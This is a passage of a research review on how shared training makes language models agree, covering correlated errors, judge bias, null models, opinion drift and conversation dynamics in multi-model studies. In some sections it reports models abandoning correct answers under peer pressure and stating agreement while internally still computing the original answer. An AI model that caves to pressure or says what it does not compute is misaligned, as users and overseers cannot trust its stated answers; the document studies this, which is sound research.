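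Similarity can also distort a study when a model grades the answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Cross-value studies sometimes need a judge too, for instance to decide whether a compromise is reasonable. A judge that resembles the two negotiating models may approve of their compromise for the same reason that they reached it. This extrapolates from a study of correctness judgments, but researchers can check it by having people judge a sample.

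### Forecasts

Forecasting questions are closer to matters of judgment, since nobody knows the answer at the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of a yes. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast and correlated these errors between models. The correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

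Some of the events happened before the models finished training, so the models may have read about them. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right with extreme confidence, and 27.1% of the questions met that test. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, against 0.77 for the full set. The filter misses questions whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen, but such leaks would probably make the models look less alike.

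A bigger problem is that both errors contain the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and have nothing in common. Each gives random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half of the events happen. Whenever an event happens, both forecasts are too low, and whenever it doesn't, both are too high. If $s$ is the variance of the outcomes and $v$ the variance of each set of forecasts, their errors correlate at

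$$\frac{s}{s+v} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86.$$

That is higher than any of the correlations between the real models. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. So 0.77 doesn't measure how much the three models have in common.

Spiro's other results are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The overestimate was largest for technology questions, at 25 points. Human forecasters had made an error of the same size on technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT existed. Across five topics, the models' bias and this earlier human bias correlated at 0.87, as we would expect if the models had learned the bias from human writing. But five topics is a small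 sample, and the correlation falls just short of statistical significance.

### Open-ended answers

Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions leave little room for models to differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They had 25 models answer each request 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each pair of answers gets a score for how similar their lists are, and identical lists score 1.

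Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked the 50 most similar to each other. On average, those 50 came from about 8 different models, whereas they would all have come from a single model if every model had its own distinct way of answering.

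In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reexamined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using the original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared with them. They mainly object to comparing 0.8 with the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for answers to unrelated requests. That comparison makes 0.8 look very high, but two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even if they express quite different ideas.

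To find out how similar such answers are, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | about 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (a language model labelled the ideas) | 0.70 | 20% |
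| Same request, different ideas (a clustering algorithm separated the answers) | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. The lowest average similarity that Jiang and colleagues found between different models' answers was 0.71, about the same as for pairs of answers that express different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that the effect disappears. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But that figure comes from a test of how much single models repeat themselves, so it isn't direct evidence that different models converge.

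The count of 8 models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were completely interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. The observed count is closer to 1 than to 22, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

The models tend to choose the same metaphor for time. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. (One version of their paper calls these "two primary clusters", while another more cautiously describes two regions that stand out in a plot.) Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original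 study, where weaving appeared in only 3.3%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so answers on other topics would probably be less uniform.

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people do so when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it, because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. They leave open whether the hivemind effect is real. The models in these comparisons clearly favour the same metaphor, but they may only be reproducing how often people use it.

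### What counts as independent?

All of these studies compare the models with a baseline, and the objections to them are mostly about the choice of baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this dependence on a baseline is unavoidable, because a claim that models agree too much only makes sense relative to a null model, and several null models can be reasonable for the same data. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work.

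Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions without any contact. On half of the questions, each model answers yes with probability 0.95. On the other half, each answers yes with probability 0.55. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the first half and 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the second, or 70.5% overall.

A researcher who knows only that each model says yes 75% of the time would calculate 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. The actual agreement is 8 points higher, although neither model's answer to any particular question depends on the other's. On the scale that CAPA uses, the excess comes to 0.08/0.375 = 0.21. It exists only because some questions attract more yes answers than others. In general, if both models have the same probability $p$ of saying yes to a question, and $p$ varies from question to question, a null based on the average falls short by

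$$2\,\mathrm{Var}(p),$$

which is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 here.

The right baseline for measuring what conversation adds is 70.5%. If the two models agree 75% of the time after talking, the conversation added 4.5 points, while the cruder null would suggest it added 12.5. A researcher can avoid this error without any theory of question difficulty by asking each model every question several times on its own. The researcher can then estimate each model's probability of answering yes to each question, and use those probabilities to calculate how often the models would agree on it without talking.

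The same effect could explain the 86% agreement in the imagined study, where the simple null predicts 82%. Suppose each model chooses equal shares with probability 0.97 in four fifths of the dilemmas and 0.62 in the rest, which are harder. The average is still 90%, but silent agreement rises to 86%.

### Adding question difficulty

When researchers have only one answer per model and question, as on most leaderboards, they have to estimate these probabilities with a statistical model. Jo and colleagues use item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. In its simplest form, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

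$$\Pr(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i \theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ measures how easy the question is, and $a_i$, called discrimination, measures how strongly success depends on ability. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With $\theta_j = 0$, a question with $d_i = 1.64$ gives a probability of 0.95 and one with $d_i = 0.13$ gives 0.55, as in the example above.

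Jo and colleagues estimated these parameters for Helm and the Hugging Face leaderboard. They subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result (1 or 0) and measured how strongly these differences correlate between pairs of models. If the null model accounts for all the agreement, the correlation is about zero.

When the analysis did not account for question difficulty, most pairs of models had strongly positive correlations, much as in the earlier studies. When it allowed each question its own difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Little correlation remained on Helm.

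Goel and colleagues had tested the effect of difficulty differently. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found that CAPA was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty does not explain why more accurate models are more alike. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Goel and colleagues were trying to explain the trend across levels of accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were measuring how much agreement remains after accounting for each question's difficulty.

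Difficulty is also hard to separate from shared training, as with the irrigation dilemmas. In their main analysis, Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, so the parameters describe how tempting each wrong option is. If nearly all models choose the same wrong option, the null model treats it as tempting and predicts their agreement, even if they all learned the mistake from the same web text. This removes the kind of agreement that Kim and colleagues wanted to measure. Jo and colleagues got similar results when they gave each question a single difficulty, so their conclusion doesn't depend on this choice, but a whole question's difficulty may also reflect shared training.

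### Why uniform models can look independent

Estimating difficulty from the models' own answers can also hide how alike the models are. Suppose a researcher tests ten copies of one model that always give identical answers. On every question, either all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The item response model fits this perfectly by treating the first kind of question as extremely easy and the second as extremely hard. That leaves no unexplained agreement between the copies, so they appear to be independent.

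Jo and colleagues showed that this happens with real data. They trained 40 random forests (a standard method that combines many decision trees) to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The forests seemed uncorrelated when analysed on their own, although they were all variants of one method. They then added 17 models of two other kinds, and finally 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. The correlation among the forests became visible as the population grew more varied, because the new models got some of the "easy" questions wrong and some of the "hard" ones right.

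The same thing happened on Helm. Jo and colleagues found no excess correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. If all the models on Helm are alike in some respect, the analysis could miss that similarity too, because there would be no outside models to compare them with.

This makes the effects of a common corpus hard to measure. With only two models, as in the imagined study, a fitted measure of how strongly each dilemma favours equal shares would absorb most of what the models have in common. Adding models from more companies helps only if they were trained on different data. If they also learned from Common Crawl, their answers may just make the dilemma look "easy".

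### A null model that explains everything

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can account for any pattern of agreement. Their Theorem 1 covers any number $m$ of models that each give one of two answers. Any joint distribution of those answers can be reproduced exactly by dividing the questions into at most $2^m$ kinds and having the models answer independently within each kind.

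The proof uses the version of the imagined study in which both models choose equal shares in 83% of dilemmas, both choose unequal shares in 3%, and each model alone chooses unequal shares in 7%. We can define four kinds of dilemma, one for each of these patterns, so that the kind determines both models' answers. Once the kind is known, one model's answer gives no further information about the other's, so the answers count as independent. Together, the four kinds reproduce the 86% agreement. The same construction would work if the two models were copies of each other.

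This null model only restates the data, so nobody would seriously propose it, but less extreme versions are common. In item response theory, for example, researchers can give each language model several abilities, such as one for mathematics and one for reading. When Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities from 1 to 64, the leftover correlations moved towards zero on both leaderboards.

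Jo and colleagues conclude that researchers should decide on theoretical grounds which sources of agreement a null model may explain, and then report results under several reasonable null models. When they used a null model that gave each language model two abilities, the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard fell into two groups, which matched developer and model family rather than strengths in particular subjects. They rejected this null model because its second ability would explain away the common origins they were looking for, and concluded that the leaderboard does contain some monoculture. They could not decide about Helm, where the models differed along only one dimension, overall accuracy. This could mean that the models are independent or that they are too uniform to tell.

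### Questions without a correct answer

Most of this evidence concerns factual questions, and cross-value studies ask about fairness, blame or priorities. The measures differ in how well they transfer:

| Measure | Does it need a correct answer? | Use on value questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both err (Kim and colleagues) | Yes | Not possible, since there are no errors to select |
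| CAPA (Goel and colleagues) | Only for the chance term | Possible if the chance term uses how often each model gives each answer |
| Correlation of forecast errors (Spiro) | Yes | Possible only for the answers themselves, without subtracting an outcome |
| Similarity of texts (Jiang and colleagues) | No | Possible for written reasons, compared with different reasons for the same dilemma |
| Item response theory (Jo and colleagues) | No, if 1 stands for a particular answer | Possible, but "difficulty" changes its meaning |

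For a choice between equal and unequal shares, the adjusted form of CAPA is Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between two raters. If two models agree in 86% of dilemmas before any contact, and their separate leanings alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22. Goel and colleagues avoided this way of estimating chance agreement because option B means something different in every multiple-choice question. That objection doesn't apply here, because "share equally" means much the same in every dilemma.

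Value questions have no answer key, which affects the interpretation of agreement more than the formulas used to measure it. Models can agree on a factual question because they are both correct, and researchers can rule out that explanation by looking only at errors. They can't do this for value questions, so the answers alone don't show whether agreement comes from the shared corpus or from the dilemma itself.

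Item response theory has the same problem. Let $Y_{ij} = 1$ mean that model $j$ recommends equal shares in dilemma $i$. Then $\theta_j$ is the model's general lean towards equality and $d_i$ is how strongly the dilemma favours it. A researcher can fit this model as easily as one for exam questions, and Theorem 1 still holds because its proof doesn't depend on answers being correct. But while the difficulty of an exam question could plausibly be a property of the question itself, $d_i$ may largely reflect what people have written online about such dilemmas. A null model that includes $d_i$ therefore tests whether two models have something in common beyond what all the tested models share. This is useful for showing that two particular models are unusually close, but not for measuring how much agreement the common corpus produced, because the null model attributes that agreement to the dilemmas.

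The résumé test by Kim and colleagues comes closest to a question of judgment. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well candidates fitted a job, using 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the predicted correlation was 0.65, and sharing a company had no clear effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. As with the forecasts, the same human rating is subtracted from both models' ratings, so anything odd in the human ratings raises the correlation.

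They also simulated a job market from these ratings, in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With the models, about 20% got none. Some of that difference is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly everywhere. But it suggests that the models' judgments can be far from independent even when no model has access to another's ratings.

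A comparison with people would avoid some of these problems. If models agree on a set of dilemmas much more often than people do, the dilemmas alone probably don't explain the agreement. Jo and colleagues point out that such a baseline requires choosing a reference population, and the choice matters a great deal for values. Models might look much more uniform than a worldwide sample but about as uniform as the people who write most of the English-language web.

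It is also unknown whether more capable models agree more about values, as they do in their factual mistakes. Researchers could test this by measuring capability on factual questions and agreement on dilemmas. If more capable models do agree more about values, their agreement before any conversation will rise with each generation. Cross-value studies that count only final agreement will then show rising agreement even if conversation adds nothing.

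## How can inherited agreement look like agreement reached in conversation?

Two models can begin a conversation disagreeing and end it agreeing because of what they already had in common, and the transcript will look like persuasion. This can happen in at least six ways. In some, the conversation changes nothing, while in others it changes the models' answers but would have changed them in the same way whatever values the two developers had tried to give their models.

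### The models already agreed

In the simplest case, both models would have given the same answer anyway, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen's pairs often did before any contact. A researcher can try to exclude these cases by keeping only the dilemmas on which the models' first answers differ. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, selected their conversations this way.

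This works only if the first answer reliably shows the model's position. Language models usually sample their answers from a probability distribution, so a model that strongly favours equal shares will occasionally open with an unequal split. Suppose that both models choose equal shares with probability 0.9 every time they answer, whatever their partner writes. Their first answers will differ in 18% of dilemmas. If the researcher keeps only those dilemmas and asks again, agreement will rise from 0% to 82%, even though neither model has influenced the other.

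Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The effect is weaker when the probability of choosing equal shares varies between dilemmas. If each model chooses equal shares with probability 0.97 in four fifths of the dilemmas and 0.62 in the rest, the same procedure gives about 67% agreement, which could still easily be mistaken for successful persuasion. Simhi and colleagues avoided the problem by having their models always pick the most probable next word. This removes the randomness, but it also prevents researchers from seeing how close a model was to answering differently.

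### Both models pick the same obvious option

Sometimes two models have no view on a question but default to the same option when they have to choose. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, most models compared time to a river. Aharon and colleagues found that models could often coordinate without communicating by choosing whichever option stood out.

Inherited agreement is easy to overlook when the models have many options, because a match seems unlikely. Suppose the two farms can divide the water in ten ways. Two models choosing at random would match 10% of the time. If each picks the even split 80% of the time and spreads its other choices evenly, they match 64% of the time. In a conversation, the transcript would show one model proposing the even split and the other accepting, but the second model would probably have made the same offer if it had spoken first.

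The value objectives may be irrelevant to such an exchange. A model trained to favour merit can still suggest an even split if the dilemma doesn't include who contributed what. Models may also recognise a well-known game and repeat its textbook solution, which is a particular problem for studies of conventions.

### Discussion returns the group to the model's default

Models assigned a starting position can also end up at the position they would have taken without the assignment. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *The Deliberative Illusion*, using 710 everyday moral dilemmas on which people had disagreed and 1,044 yes-or-no questions based on news articles. They broke the background to each question into short facts, then gave each agent some of the facts and a starting stance of yes or no. The agents, all running on the same model, discussed the question for three rounds.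 In some groups, every agent read every other agent's messages. In others, messages passed along a chain or through a tree.

Wan and colleagues also put each question to the model directly, with no discussion, and checked how often the group's final majority gave the same answer. The ranges cover the three ways of passing messages:

| Model | Match on moral dilemmas | Match on news questions |
|---|---|---|
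| GPT-4.1 | 72–76% | 73–75% |
| Gemini 3 | 68–71% | 59–66% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 66–69% | 70–73% |

They conclude that discussion often pulls a group towards the position its model already favours. But the match rates alone are weaker evidence than they look. If the direct answer and the group majority were each yes on 75% of questions, they would match 62.5% of the time by chance. Comparing groups with identical starting stances would be more informative, because it would show whether those whose model favours yes end on yes more often.

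The groups didn't always return to the default, either. Wan and colleagues ran a separate test on clearer moral cases, which the model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. After discussion, the groups got about a fifth of these wrong.

Lost information may explain the pull. Wan and colleagues tracked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages. With GPT-4.1 on the news questions, groups in which every agent read every other agent's messages lost 67.8% of the important facts by the third round, compared with 19.2% for agents that didn't interact. The surviving facts were also more general than the lost ones. In the irrigation dilemma, the agents might stop mentioning that one farm's crop will die by August, or that the other farm paid for the canal. Those details are why need and merit favor different farms. Without them, the agents are just deciding how two farms should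 share some water, and both models have the same default answer to that.

Wan and colleagues didn't test this last step. Their results are consistent with it, since GPT-4.1 lost the most facts and also matched its direct answers most often, but three models are too few to establish a link.

A group made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the important facts, while a group of three OpenAI models kept 35.7%. Most of this difference probably comes from including two models that lose fewer facts, though Wan and colleagues suggest that diversity slows the loss. Single-model groups kept 32.2% with GPT-4.1, 64.8% with Gemini 3 and 71.5% with Qwen 3.5. The average of these is 56%, only slightly below the mixed group's result.

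The match rates come from groups that ran on one model, so they show a return to that model's default. In a study of two models with different values, such a return would look like compromise only if the models shared a default. They often might, since models tend to give similar answers when asked separately, but the researcher has to check whether they do.

### Both models drift the same way

An inherited update rule can have an even stronger effect, because it can erase the starting positions altogether. Suppose that two models state how confident they are, from 0 to 1, that equal shares are fair. Call these numbers $x$ and $y$. In the classical theory of opinion dynamics, each model moves some fraction $w$ of the way towards the other:

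$$x' = x + w(y-x), \qquad y' = y + w(x-y).$$

If we add the two equations, the terms with $w$ cancel, so $x' + y' = x + y$. The average opinion never changes, so the models can only agree on the average of their starting positions. Their value objectives would therefore visibly affect the outcome.

Now suppose that both models also have a habit of becoming slightly more confident at each exchange, by an amount $b$. They still approach each other as before, but their average rises by $b$ each time. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, works this out for whole populations. If $m(t)$ is the average after $t$ exchanges, then $m(t+1) = m(t) + b$. After two exchanges the average is $m(0) + 2b$, after three it is $m(0) + 3b$, and since confidence cannot exceed 1,

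$$m(T) = \min\{1,\; m(0) + Tb\}.$$

With $b = 0.02$, a pair that starts at an average of 0.3 reaches full confidence after 35 exchanges, and a pair that starts at 0.7 gets there after 15. After that, nobody can tell the pairs apart, so the starting opinions affect only how long the process takes. A researcher would see a need model and a merit model become equally convinced of equal shares, but any two models with the same drift would do the same, whatever their values.

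Dhayalkar measured this drift in eight models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. He used 45 claims, of which 15 were true, 15 were popular falsehoods (for example, that goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 were uncertain. Each model received a chat history in which it had already stated one of seven levels of confidence. It then read a peer's opinion, also at one of seven levels and in one of four wordings, and gave a new answer. With a control condition that had no peer message, this came to 9,135 measurements per model and 73,080 in total. The table shows how far an exchange moved the two parties' average confidence:

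| Model | Drift on true claims (points) | Drift on false claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +22.9 | +24.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | +10.0 | +9.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | +0.3 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | +6.9 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | +10.2 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | +10.7 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +18.7 | −8.8 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | +5.0 | −8.4 |

The two smallest models became more confident of almost any claim, true or false, which looks like a general tendency to agree. Llama 3.1 became more confident of true claims and less confident of false ones, so its groups seem to have returned to what the model had already learned. Either kind of drift can erase the starting opinions. Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, and for these three models the final average hardly depended on the initial one. For the 3-billion-parameter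 Qwen model, the final average still clearly depended on the initial one, and the other four models fell in between.

Dhayalkar simulated the large populations using a function built from each model's measured responses, rather than running the language models themselves. He also ran real groups of 12 agents for eight rounds, and their results broadly matched the simulations.

But a constant $b$ is too simple. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Gemma 3 have a slightly negative average drift on false claims, yet their simulated populations ended up believing the false claims in 83% and 88% of runs. This is probably because the drift depends on the opinions involved, and a group encounters some combinations of opinions far more often than others. To predict where two models will end up, a researcher has to measure the drift at the opinions the models hold during the conversation.

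The models also changed their stated confidence when they received no peer message. When they did receive one, between 22% and 68% of updates, depending on the model, went beyond both the model's own opinion and its peer's. Leaving out updates in the same direction as the model's drift without a peer lowers the range to between 4% and 38%. A good part of what looks like a reaction to the peer therefore happens when the model is simply asked again.

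All these claims are about matters of fact, so the study doesn't show that models drift towards equal shares or any other moral position. The eight models also don't share one bias, since some drift in opposite directions on false claims. Two particular models may still drift the same way on a given set of dilemmas.

### What a smooth rise in agreement can show

Simhi and colleagues studied how agreement builds up over a conversation between two copies of the same model. They used prompts to give the copies opposing personas, so that one preferred option A and the other option B. For ten rounds, the pairs discussed subjective choices, such as whether a manager should put a business goal ahead of avoiding harm. The researchers removed each stated decision from the messages before passing them on, so that only the arguments could influence the partner.

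They described the result with two numbers. Let $u$ be the probability that a disagreeing pair agrees at the next turn, and $v$ the probability that an agreeing pair disagrees again. If a share $p(t)$ of the pairs agree at turn $t$, then

$$p(t+1) = (1-v)\,p(t) + u\,(1-p(t)).$$

The share stops changing when the pairs that reach agreement balance the pairs that lose it, which happens at $\pi = u/(u+v)$. At every turn, the distance from that level shrinks by the factor $\lambda = 1-u-v$. All the pairs begin in disagreement, so $p(0) = 0$ and

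$$p(t) = \pi\,(1-\lambda^t).$$

With made-up values of $u = 0.2$ and $v = 0.05$, agreement is 20% after one turn, 46% after three and 75% after ten, and it approaches 80% as the conversation continues.

The formula was off by an average of 7.06 percentage points across three models and five sets of scenarios, compared with 12.22 points for guessing that agreement stays constant. A more complicated version that also used the turn before last did only slightly better, at 6.26 points.

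We should therefore expect a steady rise that levels off even from two copies of one model with different instructions. Finding such a curve in a cross-value study does not alone show that two sets of trained values can be reconciled. The good fit doesn't show that values are irrelevant either, because they could affect $u$ and $v$. If a need model and a merit model moved into agreement much more slowly than two copies of either one, the difference would be worth reporting. Every model in these conversations also had a partner, so we can't rule out that some changed sides only because the effect of the persona prompt wore off.

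### The models give way in words only

Simhi and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect agreement in the models' internal activity. Its readings swung back and forth in single conversations and revealed little, but averages over many conversations showed that models stated their agreement before their internal activity caught up. Just after a model switched sides, its internal activity still differed from that of models that had agreed from the start, and the difference shrank over the next few turns.

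*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) examined what a model still computes when it gives in to its peers. Ni and Zou asked questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model answered first alone, then again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody in the transcript mentioned Spain. Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which estimates what words a model's internal state is preparing it to produce, to check whether Spain was still present in that state when the model said Rome.

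Their score is the share of selected layers in which the original country or city ranks among the top 100 word fragments, minus the same share for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means that the original premise is no more visible than the unrelated one. They repeated the test with the model's own earlier answer hidden from it:

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Gave in, answer hidden | Score when it gave in, answer visible | Score when it gave in, answer hidden |
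|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Models that switched to their peers' answer were apparently still computing the original one, Spain, and a control condition suggests that this was not merely because the question remained in the prompt. When a coordinator ordered every agent to give a certain answer, the score fell to 0.25 for the smaller Qwen model and to 0.04 or less for the others, so models given this order apparently mostly stopped computing the original answer.

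Ni and Zou caution that representing a premise is not the same as believing it. They tried to test whether the premise could still affect the answer by artificially strengthening it inside models that had given in. This restored the original answer in up to 41% of cases for the smaller Qwen model and 19% for the larger one, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place. Strengthening the premise had no such effect in Gemma or Llama.

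In the imagined study, the merit model might write that equal shares are fair while still computing why the harder-working farm should get more. A count of final answers would record this as reconciliation. However, questions about geography are very different from questions about fairness, and scripted peers that repeat one sentence are not much like a negotiating partner. In free debate, only Llama gave in often enough for Ni and Zou to test it, and those 29 agents scored 0.20.

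The rates at which models gave in are perhaps more useful to experimenters than the internal readings. The smaller Qwen model gave in to its peers in 8% of cases when it could see its earlier answer and in 89% when it could not. A researcher who cuts that answer from the transcript to save space could therefore make a model much more likely to give in without changing its values.

### The text settles down without a partner

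Cross-value studies sometimes measure how similar the models' writing becomes instead of counting verdicts. Long generated text tends to settle into a narrow range, whoever reads it. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model write to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic, roles or goal. They ran this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They split the text into blocks of ten rounds and used an embedding model to measure how far each block's meaning had moved from that of the first block.

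The models' vocabulary kept growing throughout, but the meaning of their text soon stopped moving away from where it began. Over the last 500 rounds, its average distance from the first block was 0.19, on a scale where identical texts score 0. In a separate comparison, Reddit discussions between people moved 0.14 further on average than model conversations matched by topic and length. "Collapse" is a strong word for some of this, since the variety of meanings within the models' text fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

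In the condition most important to the question of inheritance, Kong and colleagues had each of four models read and continue its own text for 200 rounds. The distance from the first block rose early and then levelled off, much as it did in groups, so this pattern does not require a partner. If two models' arguments about irrigation settle into a stable set of themes after 20 turns, each model might have settled just as quickly on its own. Only a solo-generation control, in which each model writes the same amount without a partner, can rule that out.

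Kong and colleagues also put GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 in one group. Mixing the three developers' models did not reliably increase the variety of the text. But they ran this condition only three times, so they could have missed a small or moderate effect.

The models settled down, but the results suggest that they did not become alike. Kong and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of the five models had written a passage, then applied it to the 1,000-round runs. It gave the correct model an average probability of between 0.72 and 0.99, compared with 0.20 for guessing. The models' values did not converge either. Over 200 rounds, the writing of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved towards collectivism, while that of GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 moved towards individualism. However, all four shifted from making statements towards asking questions. In a cross-value study, a researcher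 could easily mistake that shift for growing openness to the other side.

### Where do these tendencies come from?

The evidence seldom lets us attribute any of these effects to a single stage of training. None of these five studies compared base models with their post-trained versions on the effect it studied.

| What happens | Likelier source | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The models already agree | Pretraining and post-training together | Base models' answers to the same dilemmas |
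| They pick the same obvious option | Pretraining, since people's writing favours the same options | Whether base models choose it as often |
| Discussion returns to the default | Whatever produced the default, quite possibly post-training | Direct answers before and after post-training |
| They drift the same way | Post-training | The drift of base models |
| They give way in words | Post-training | The same peer pressure on base models |
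| The text settles down alone | Generation itself, using habits from pretraining | Long runs with base models |

The case for post-training in the fourth and fifth rows rests mainly on the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning makes models far more likely to abandon a correct answer. Dhayalkar's results add a little support. Four of his models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and were presumably pretrained on much the same text, yet their drift on false claims ranges from +24.8 to −7.0 points. Similar pretraining data evidently does not determine the drift, though these models also differ in size.

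Kong and colleagues tested two ways post-training might explain why text settles down when a model writes alone. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, which cut its tendency to go along with others by 58%, and the text still settled. It also settled in two models that hobbyists had fine-tuned to refuse less. These results weaken both explanations, but post-training could still be a cause, because a model that refuses less still has most of its post-training.

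They propose that text already in the conversation makes similar text more probable from either model, and each new turn adds more of it. In Llama 3 8B they found internal components that look up how an earlier passage continued and promote the same continuation. In 61% of 759 such events, the repeated continuation was the model's top prediction. But models learn during pretraining to continue patterns, so even "generation itself" is partly inherited. Two models from different companies would both have learned to do this, even if their corpora had no web pages in common.

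### Inherited conflict

Shared training can also produce conflict that has nothing to do with different values. Suppose both models learned from negotiation guides to open with a high demand. Each asks for 60% of the water, there isn't enough, and the talks fail. They fail because the models behave identically, and two copies of the same model would have clashed too. A researcher who attributes the failure to a conflict between need and merit is blaming a difference between the models for something their similarity caused.

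Models may also reproduce a learned script of rivalry. Fiction, business news and accounts of war contain many stories in which powerful rivals distrust and fight each other. If a prompt introduces the partner as a competing company's AI, both models may act out that story, whatever their value objectives.

No study here tests this directly. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It changed only what the prompt said about the relations between agents. In one experiment, groups of three agents running on the same model repeatedly decided how many fish to take from a shared stock, which would collapse if they took too many. Some prompts said whether the agents regarded each other favourably or unfavourably. Others described how far the agents trusted each other, or how they responded to each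 other's proposals.

Groups with entirely positive relations generally managed the fish stock better than groups with entirely negative ones. The difference was statistically clear in 10 of 12 combinations of model and type of relation. In one pair of example runs, the groups already behaved differently in the first month, before the agents had any experience of each other. The group with positive attitudes divided a sustainable catch equally, while the group with a mixture of positive and negative attitudes overfished.

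The agents were also instructed to take these relations into account, so part of the effect is just instruction-following. But a statement that one agent dislikes another doesn't specify how many fish to take. The models had to connect dislike with overfishing themselves, and they presumably learned that connection in training, though the experiment can't show at which stage.

Even a prompt saying that all relations were neutral made groups behave differently from groups whose prompt didn't mention relations. A cross-value study may therefore change the amount of conflict before the first message, just by telling each model who its partner is. If two copies of one model, with the same value objective and the same introduction, fight over the water as often as a pair with one favoring need and the other merit, then the difference in values did not cause the fighting.

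## Do groups of models form conventions or recall them?

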